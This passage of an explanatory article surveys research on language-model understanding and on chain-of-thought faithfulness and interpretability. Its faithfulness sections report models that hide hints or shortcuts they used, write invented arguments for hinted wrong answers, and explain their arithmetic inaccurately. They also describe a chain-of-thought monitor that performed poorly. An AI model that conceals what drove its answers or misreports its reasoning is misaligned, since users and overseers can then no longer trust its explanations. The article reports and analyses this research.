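The guarantee covers only interpretations that people have. If a model can have others, it may be right about everything in *S* and wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to use the scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, and afterwards it seemed to recognize this.

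"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When they had to say whether something was an example of the concept, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 1.

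The comparison with people is the weakest point, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who can define a concept misapply it. They give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but many students can recite a definition they can't use. Rhyme is also an awkward test for a system that learns from text, since spelling is an unreliable guide to sound. The researchers did check whether giving a definition was too easy a test of understanding by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. The model's later answers improved only modestly.

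In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 2% and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1.5%. Yet R1 had failed 39% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example, about as many as the other models, so it may have misapplied concepts in a consistent way.

### Using one rule in several ways

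The Santa Fe group has since carried this idea over to grid puzzles and tested newer models. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to use its rule in five other ways, each in a fresh session:

- write a program that applies the rule
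- judge whether five before-and-after pairs follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work back from a final grid to a possible starting grid

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% of the puzzles but passed all five other tests on only 38%. Kimi K2.5 solved 63% and passed all five on 39%, so the two models were closer on these tests than on the usual score. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

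Part of this drop is expected by chance, because a model that passes each test 85% of the time, independently, passes all five only 44% of the time. To separate this effect from a missing concept, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tests once, compared with 20.2% when given one test five times. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and only a small part comes from having to use the rule in a different way.

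Beger and colleagues also compared each model's programs with its other answers. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another test, the program agreed with the mistake only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. This shows that most of these mistakes did not come from faithfully applying a slightly wrong rule, although low agreement is almost inevitable because a wrong answer contradicts any program that handles that case correctly. The researchers mostly used low reasoning settings and did not measure how often people pass all five tests, so it is hard to say how poor a score of 8% is.

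*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) kept the usual task but used ten test grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles. The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved all ten grids on 23% of the puzzles and at least one on 93%. If each rule it used had worked on either all ten grids or none, both figures would have been about 63%. If it had instead had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. It seems to have used many rules that worked for some grids and not others, although copying errors probably contributed, since a single wrong cell made a grid count as wrong.

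The model's activations also tended to be similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving objects, even when the puzzles looked different. This is evidence of something more general, but Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses this similarity to find its answers.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that can also be used to calculate forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

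They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It saw no language, but it learned by predicting the next token, as language models do. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict forces. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

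where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. A network that already worked with masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn this.

The network predicted forces poorly even for our own solar system. When the researchers looked for the formula that best described its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a model given the true masses and positions.

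This experiment separates prediction from a general model of the world because one can extend an orbit by fitting an ellipse, without knowing anything about forces. Kepler's method and Newton's give the same positions, so testing a network on more orbits would not reveal which one it uses, but a question about forces can. Vafa and colleagues similarly found that a network trained on the board game Othello often reconstructed a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one, although other researchers have found board positions inside such networks.

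The network's predictions were still poor when the researchers rescaled the forces in our solar system so that a planet's mass didn't matter. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed to recover Newton's law. These results count against the objection that the network failed because it could not work out the masses it needed, since a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit when the sun is so much heavier.

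Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer a better objection. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighboring tokens meant neighboring places. It never learned an accurate map, so it could not calculate distances. Liu and colleagues trained other transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. Then they used probes, small models trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations.

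The probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from networks given the last 100 positions, and the force almost perfectly from networks given only the last two. Transformers can therefore learn something like Newton's law, but the networks that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, so training that rewards only accurate prediction would favor Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not show that the networks that computed forces could apply that knowledge to a new task.

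Both experiments used small, purpose-built networks. Commercial language models are trained on many textbooks that state Newton's law, and they can recite it, so the orbit study gives little evidence about how much physics they have learned. It does weaken the argument that a network must learn the process that produced its data to predict the data well.

### Facts that work in one direction

In an older paper, *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models trained on a fact stated as "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama on statements about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the models were given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

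*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" need not follow from "A is B". For example, every whale is a mammal, but not every mammal is a whale. The reversals in the celebrity experiment were valid, however, because each description applied to only one person, so the models' failures there still count as errors.

Researchers now understand the reversal curse better and can reduce it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on the forward statement leaves the parameters that would store the reverse at zero. More text doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in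 both directions, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reversed questions.

Even then, a model may not have learned a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several such remedies in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* and found that they work only if the model has to predict the missing name during training. They also found that networks seem to store the two directions as separate entries. This later work is mostly about training methods, so it doesn't show how often the newest commercial models still fail. Someone who asks a model about an obscure person may do better to start with the name, if that is how people usually write about them.

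## Does the written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

Beger and colleagues asked models to state the rule behind a grid puzzle, but could not be sure that a model had used the rule it stated. Similarly, a reasoning model's chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer.

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Asked how many cups of seed a man needs to feed his birds one cup a day from December to February, a model might write "31 + 31 + 28 = 90". This is faithful if the network got 90 by adding the days in each month, but not if it recalled 90 from a copy of the exercise in its training data and then wrote a sum to match. Similarly, one Claude model has described carrying digits when its network added in another way.

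People often confuse faithfulness with usefulness or monitorability. A chain of thought is useful if writing it makes the answer more likely to be right. It is monitorable for a particular behavior if a reader can detect that behavior from the text. Suppose a model copied leaked answers, always disclosed the copying, and then wrote an invented derivation. A reader could easily detect the copying, even though most of the text would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

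Monitoring can also fail when the reader has all the relevant information. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models vote on whether DeepSeek-14B had analyzed security flaws in code correctly. The voters saw the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. Their verdicts matched those of human reviewers 42% of the time, whereas always voting "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, all three accepted an explanation of a memory error that the human reviewers rejected as technically impossible.

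### What each test can prove

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide faithfulness into three conditions on the prompt *P*, the chain of thought *C* and the answer *A*:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. *H* measures uncertainty, so someone who reads only the chain of thought can tell what the answer will be.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once one has read the chain of thought, the prompt gives no further information about the answer.
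- Necessity: changing *C* changes *A*.

The formula for completeness can count a chain of thought as complete even when it never mentions the hint that the answer came from. If a model copies its answer from a hint in the prompt and then writes a convincing argument for it, the argument already reveals the answer, so the prompt adds no further information. Researchers who plant hints therefore check whether the chain of thought mentions them.

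| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Add a cue that changes the answer, then look for it in the chain of thought | The text omits something that affected the answer | Whether the rest of the text is accurate |
| Truncation | Cut the text short and ask for the answer at once | The answer did not depend on the missing part | Whether the missing part was a true description |
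| Corrupted or replaced steps | Change a number, delete a sentence or substitute other text | Whether the answer depends on that text | Whether the text means to the network what it means to a reader |
| Probe | Train a small classifier to read the eventual answer from the activations | The activations already contain information about the answer | Whether the network is using that information |

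Truncating a chain of thought tests whether the answer depends on the written steps, not whether those steps accurately describe the calculation. A network might add 31, 31 and 28 internally and then write out the same sum. Cutting the written sum would not change the answer, even though it accurately describes how the network calculated it.

### The tests of 2023

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced planted hints in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on the next question and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern.

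In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model. One question said that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its working, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so the text had clearly affected the answer.

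How much the answer depended on the chain of thought varied by subject. Truncating the text changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The text could also affect answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, the model scored 42% without a chain of thought and 43% with one, yet its answers depended more on the text there than in any other task except algebra. On most tasks, larger models depended less on the text, perhaps because they could answer more questions without it.

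Lanham and colleagues also reworded the chains of thought, and accuracy changed little. This suggests that the model was using the meaning of the text rather than information hidden in its phrasing.

### Hints that models did not mention

In April 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with planted hints. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. Others were more troubling. In one, Anthropic told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave it an answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information.

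When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized access, Claude's rate was 41% and DeepSeek-R1's was 19%. Chains of thought that omitted the hints were substantially longer than those that mentioned them, so the models were not leaving hints out to save space.

The researchers at Anthropic expected a model to mention hints more often if it had learned to rely more on its chain of thought. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and coding problems. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first but leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the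 time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

A disclosure rate of 25% measures one kind of omission, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of what Claude writes is false. The test also used multiple-choice questions, which Anthropic acknowledges the models could usually answer without a chain of thought.

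The rate also depends on how it is measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice Anthropic's figure. The likely reasons are more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Still, the model did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers that hints influenced.

Reasoning models seem to mention what influenced their answers more often than ordinary models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested seven kinds of cue. When a cue changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue 59% of the time for one kind, between 6% and 34% for five others, and never for the last. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did so no more than 7% of the time for any kind.

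Many users see only an explanation written after the answer, which can leave out information that was in the chain of thought. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" in the chain of thought. When asked to explain its output, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible planted thoughts 35.3% of the time and extreme ones 5.1% of the time.

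A reader can learn something from a chain of thought that mentions a shortcut, but the lack of any mention is poor evidence that the model didn't take one.

### Text about the wrong maze

The hint studies concern what a chain of thought leaves out. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University asked whether the text needs to be about the problem at all. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. For each maze, the training text included a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. A\* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

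f = g + h

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the number of rows plus columns still separating the cell from the goal. A cell four steps from the start, two rows and three columns from the goal, has a value of 4 + 5 = 9. The record lists every cell the algorithm considers, so a program can check each line of a record that a model writes.

The researchers then trained other models on records they had swapped between mazes, so that each record had the right form but described a search through a different maze. The table shows results for models trained on 500,000 mazes without loops. The last column covers cave-like mazes, which the models had not seen in training.

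| Training text | Correct paths, familiar kind of maze | Correct paths that came with a valid record | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Correct search records | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Swapped search records | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

Training on irrelevant records worked slightly better than training on correct ones and far better than training on none. On another kind of maze, which could contain loops, the model trained on irrelevant records scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct records. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths then raised the second model's score to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

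This shows that intermediate text can improve answers without describing how the model gets them, since a search through a different maze cannot lead to the right path. The result is weaker evidence about commercial models, because the text they learn from usually does concern the problem. Models trained on correct records mostly wrote valid ones on familiar mazes, even though a single illegal step made a record invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pretrained language model, and got largely similar results.

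Accuracy dipped when the researchers swapped only some of the records and recovered when they swapped all of them. They infer that consistency matters more than meaning. Perhaps a network can learn to ignore text only if it is always irrelevant.

### Dots in place of words

Irrelevant text might help because every extra token lets the network do more computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots. In one of their tasks, the network gets a list of digit pairs and has to determine whether any three add up to 00, ignoring carries. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because in 10, 73 and 27 both the first digits and the second digits add up to ten. A written solution would list the sums of all six pairs (11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90) and find that adding 10 to 90 gives 00.

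A transformer with 34 million parameters learned to solve this task perfectly when it produced dots before answering, but did poorly when it had to answer immediately. It can work out a different pair at each dot because no sum depends on another. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions whose steps could run in parallel.

Dots cannot replace written reasoning steps in every problem. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a result from the last layer cannot return to the first unless the model writes it out as a token. Dots carry no results back, so they allow more calculations side by side but not a longer sequence of them. Following a ball under three cups through hundreds of swaps takes a long sequence, because each position depends on the one before. Pfau and colleagues explain that written steps give a transformer power on problems like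 this that dots do not.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler dots in a commercial-scale model, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 61% to 70% on questions that require looking up one fact to find another. The dots helped only when they came after the question, as one would expect if the network was using the extra tokens to process it. The gains are modest, but they show that a large model can do some useful computation that does not appear in its text.

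### How many steps affect the answer?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in ordinary mathematics problems. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, and averaged the two effects:

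score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

If changing a step lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.20 when they are altered, the step's score is 0.11. The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. By this measure, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

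Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps reduced accuracy only slightly, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly made it collapse. When Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains of thought, its solutions shrank from 732 tokens to 488 and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

Sound reasoning would also contain some low-scoring steps, such as checking a sum that is already correct, which does not change the result. The measurement with altered earlier steps partly addresses this objection, because a correct check should lead to the right answer even when the earlier numbers are wrong. In one published example, the model ignored such a check and gave the wrong answer. But a step that has no effect on the answer can still describe the calculation accurately, so 30% to 60% is not the share of steps that are false.

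Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the chain of thought, a method that also works for closed models. On school mathematics problems, a deletion changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could write out steps, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. This may be because the remaining sentences contained the same information.

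They credit o4-mini's result to reinforcement learning, an explanation outsiders cannot confirm. Since OpenAI withholds the raw chain of thought, the deleted sentences must have come from the steps o4-mini shows users.

Models are less likely to answer from memory when the facts are made up. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small models invented facts, such as "the owner of Mib is Tarn" and "the teacher of Tarn is Sobo", and asked questions that required two to six such steps. They then replaced the activations at a written step with activations from a run in which that step had named someone else. If the model was using the step, its answer should change to a predictable name.

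The replacement changed the answer for 76.9% of the steps written by Qwen3-4B, compared with 11.3% when it was made at a random position. Editing the text instead, which is the usual kind of test, changed the answer 88.2% of the time, so that test may overstate how much a network relies on its steps. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the replacement's success rate fell from 68% on two-step questions to 30% on six-step ones. These questions are simple lookups, but the results show that models can use the meaning of their written steps.

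### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked at how early in a chain of thought one can tell what the final answer will be. They used two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux consists of exam questions that mostly call for recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

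- A probe read the choice from the activations.
- The model had to stop and answer at once.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which option it had settled on, if any.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before Gemini could find a conclusion in the text. On the science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved at similar rates, at least for DeepSeek-R1.

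The researchers measured this by comparing how steeply the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose over the chain of thought. In a made-up example, if the probe's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points from start to finish and Gemini's by 52, the difference in slope would be 0.42. A value near zero means new text improves both predictions by about the same amount.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with Gemini | Forced answer compared with Gemini |
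|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the text "performative" when it still reads like deliberation after the model is confident of its answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the model's choice with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

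Another question was what a line of code would output in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. The difference between the versions came up in the text at the 38th step, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time. Here the text seems to have reflected what was happening inside the network as it happened.

Remarks such as "wait" or "aha" were also more common when the probe was less confident, at least when whole responses are compared. Gemini labeled every step in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. On recall questions, there were 20 such steps per thousand in responses where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout and 45 per thousand in the rest, so the remarks are more than a habit of style.

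The timing of the written reconsiderations was less regular. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were twice as common just after a shift in the probe's prediction, but not on the science questions. GPT-OSS's reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed with the size of the window the researchers used, so they do not show that a written "wait" marks when the network changes internally.

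Stopping the chain of thought once the probe was confident enough saved up to 80% of the tokens on recall questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy. In one setting for DeepSeek-R1, it saved 68% of the tokens on recall questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

This experiment supports those who distrust chains of thought, because a reader of the New World Order example would think the model was still deciding. It also supports those who see real reasoning in them, because DeepSeek-R1's answers to the science questions were mostly not available at the start and emerged as it wrote.

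"Performative" may be too harsh a word for some of the easy cases, where the model could be checking a tentative answer, much as a person with a strong hunch checks the other options before answering. A probe that predicts the final answer doesn't rule this out, since most tentative answers to easy questions are right and checking doesn't change them.

### Is it thinking?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should not call a model's chain of thought thinking. Models learn from text in which people write "hmm" and "aha", so they will produce such words whether or not anything comparable happens inside them. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. The length of the text does not indicate effort either. A model they trained on complicated mazes often failed on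 an empty grid, where the path is obvious, and in many cases kept writing until it reached its length limit.

They suggest that the text works like a helpful addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *X*, meaningful or not, such that

P(correct answer | T + X) > P(correct answer | T)

and training teaches the model to find it. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that this resembles mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, which fits his view that models mainly do approximate retrieval.

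Kambhampati and colleagues worry that a chain of thought can lead people to trust an answer they shouldn't. In one of their studies, people who saw the chain of thought or a summary of it were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. In another, the long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training other models, but readers rated them the least clear. The group concludes that people should base their trust in an answer on checking the solution.

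They go too far in claiming that a written "aha" cannot mark a change inside the model, because the next pass through the network differs only by that one token. A network's activations change as it processes text, and the probes in *Reasoning Theater* detected such changes more often in responses that contained remarks like this.

The main reply to Kambhampati is that models need the text to solve hard problems. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut chains of thought at many points and asked for the answer each time. For a 32-billion-parameter model working in English, accuracy averaged over all the cuts was 0.75 on school problems and 0.18 on competition problems. The model would score lower on competition problems anyway, but on those problems it also rarely gave the correct answer before the text had stated it.

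The design of the transformer supports the same conclusion. When a problem needs more steps in sequence than the network has layers, intermediate results have to pass through the written tokens. The text is then part of the computation, so it plays a larger role than Kambhampati's comparison with mumbling suggests. The network may still use the tokens differently from how a reader would understand them. But ordinary meaning is probably the easiest code for a model that has learned from human text, and the experiments with rewording and invented facts suggest that models do use it. A chain of thought for a hard problem therefore deserves more trust than one for an easy question, but less than a checked solution.

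Further training could weaken the link between the written reasoning and the computation. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. Jia and colleagues had some success in getting small models to reveal their shortcuts by blocking the direct route from prompt to answer when training updated the network. Penalizing what a model writes can have the opposite effect. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

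## What does inspecting the network's internals show?

A chain of thought can leave out what produced the answer, so researchers also study a network's activations. Recording these numbers is easy in an open-weight model, but interpreting them is much harder, because a large model produces thousands of unlabeled activations for every token at every layer.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers can use a probe to find out whether a network registers that a film review is positive. They run many reviews through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier, the probe, on these activations and the correct labels. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the review positive if the total is high enough. If the probe also does well on new reviews, the activations contain information about whether a review is positive.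 Boppana and colleagues used the same principle to predict a model's answer before the model had written out its reasoning.

The network may not use the information that a probe finds. Similarly, a letter's handwriting may reveal that the writer is left-handed, but this doesn't affect what the letter means.

Other researchers had reported that a single weighted sum of a model's activations could separate prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for memory. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. The weighted sum sorted 99.75% of them correctly, but a classifier given only the words in each prompt sorted 96% correctly. The weighted sum may therefore have detected little more than the vocabulary of mathematics problems.

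To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change that information inside the network and check whether the output changes as they predicted, a method called causal intervention. A well-known early example used Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal next moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's discs. Its training data consisted only of lists of legal moves, written as names of squares, so it never saw a board.

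Probes could read from the network's activations which squares were empty and which held a black or a white disc. Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that the probe's output showed a different color on one square. The network's predictions generally changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using something like a board to predict moves, although its training had included no description of one.

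In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the simplest probes, which had done poorly at distinguishing black discs from white, did well at distinguishing the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. A probe can therefore fail because researchers trained it on the wrong distinction. Vafa and colleagues later found that a network trained on Othello often reconstructed a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one, which suggests that such networks track the board only as far as prediction requires.

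### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers use probes and interventions to test hypotheses they already have, and circuit tracing to find new ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

The network's units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because most of them take part in many unrelated tasks. Anthropic therefore trained a second model to imitate the neurons' combined output with 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. This second model replaces only part of the original network and leaves the attention heads unchanged, according to the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

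For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer. They remove the features that contribute little, group similar ones by hand, and draw the rest as a diagram. Because the diagram describes the replacement model rather than Claude itself, they then suppress or activate the same features in Claude and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

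When the prompt was "36+59=", the diagram showed two main paths.

| Path | What its features respond to | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The two conclusions together give 95, which is three away from 92. The next candidate, 85, is seven away. The approximate path doesn't need to be exact because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within five of the true sum is enough to pick the right one. If the estimate were further off, we would expect the answer to be wrong by exactly ten.

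Claude's approximate path determines the first digit of the answer by estimating the whole sum. Claude's method has no step that corresponds to carrying a 1, which in the school method makes the first digit 9 instead of 8.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process, and that training did not require its explanations to match how it adds.

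The model's explanation was partly accurate. Claude did combine 6 and 9, apparently from a memorized table of one-digit sums, as many people do. But the rest of the explanation described how people add on paper rather than what Claude did. A user would have had no reason to doubt it, since the answer and every line of the working were correct.

The features for adding were also active in text that contained no sums. In a list of scientific references, one entry cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active here. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is some of the best evidence that a language model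 can apply a general operation in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. If the model had only memorized sums such as "36 + 59 = 95", we wouldn't expect it to use them in a list of references.

### Two steps, and a shortcut

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have recalled a similar sentence, or it could have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital.

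The diagram showed both steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had linked Dallas directly to Austin, swapping the state features should not have produced California's capital.

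But the diagram also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was apparently using a remembered association and a two-step inference at the same time. This example partly supports both the view that models retrieve answers and the view that they compute them.

The same method gave evidence of planning. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

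These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand the diagram for one prompt, and longer to test it. The examples show that a model can add, infer and plan in these ways, but not how often it does.

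### A bag of heuristics

Claude's way of adding resembles the method described in an earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). According to the paper, language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many small rules of thumb that each make some answers more likely. One neuron it describes favors results from 4 to 6. The ten numbers this neuron promotes most include 5, 05 and 005, but also 948 and 891, so the neuron would be useless by itself.

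Many weak rules can together produce an exact answer. In an invented example, one neuron might raise the scores of results between 80 and 100, a second the scores of results that end in 5, and a third the scores of results above 90. Among whole numbers, only 95 fits all three rules, so it would get the highest total score.

Claude's method is more organized than the word "bag" suggests, because it has separate paths for the size of the sum and for its last digit. But Lindsey and colleagues also call its parts heuristics. Neither account supports the idea that models look up whole sums or carry digits from right to left.

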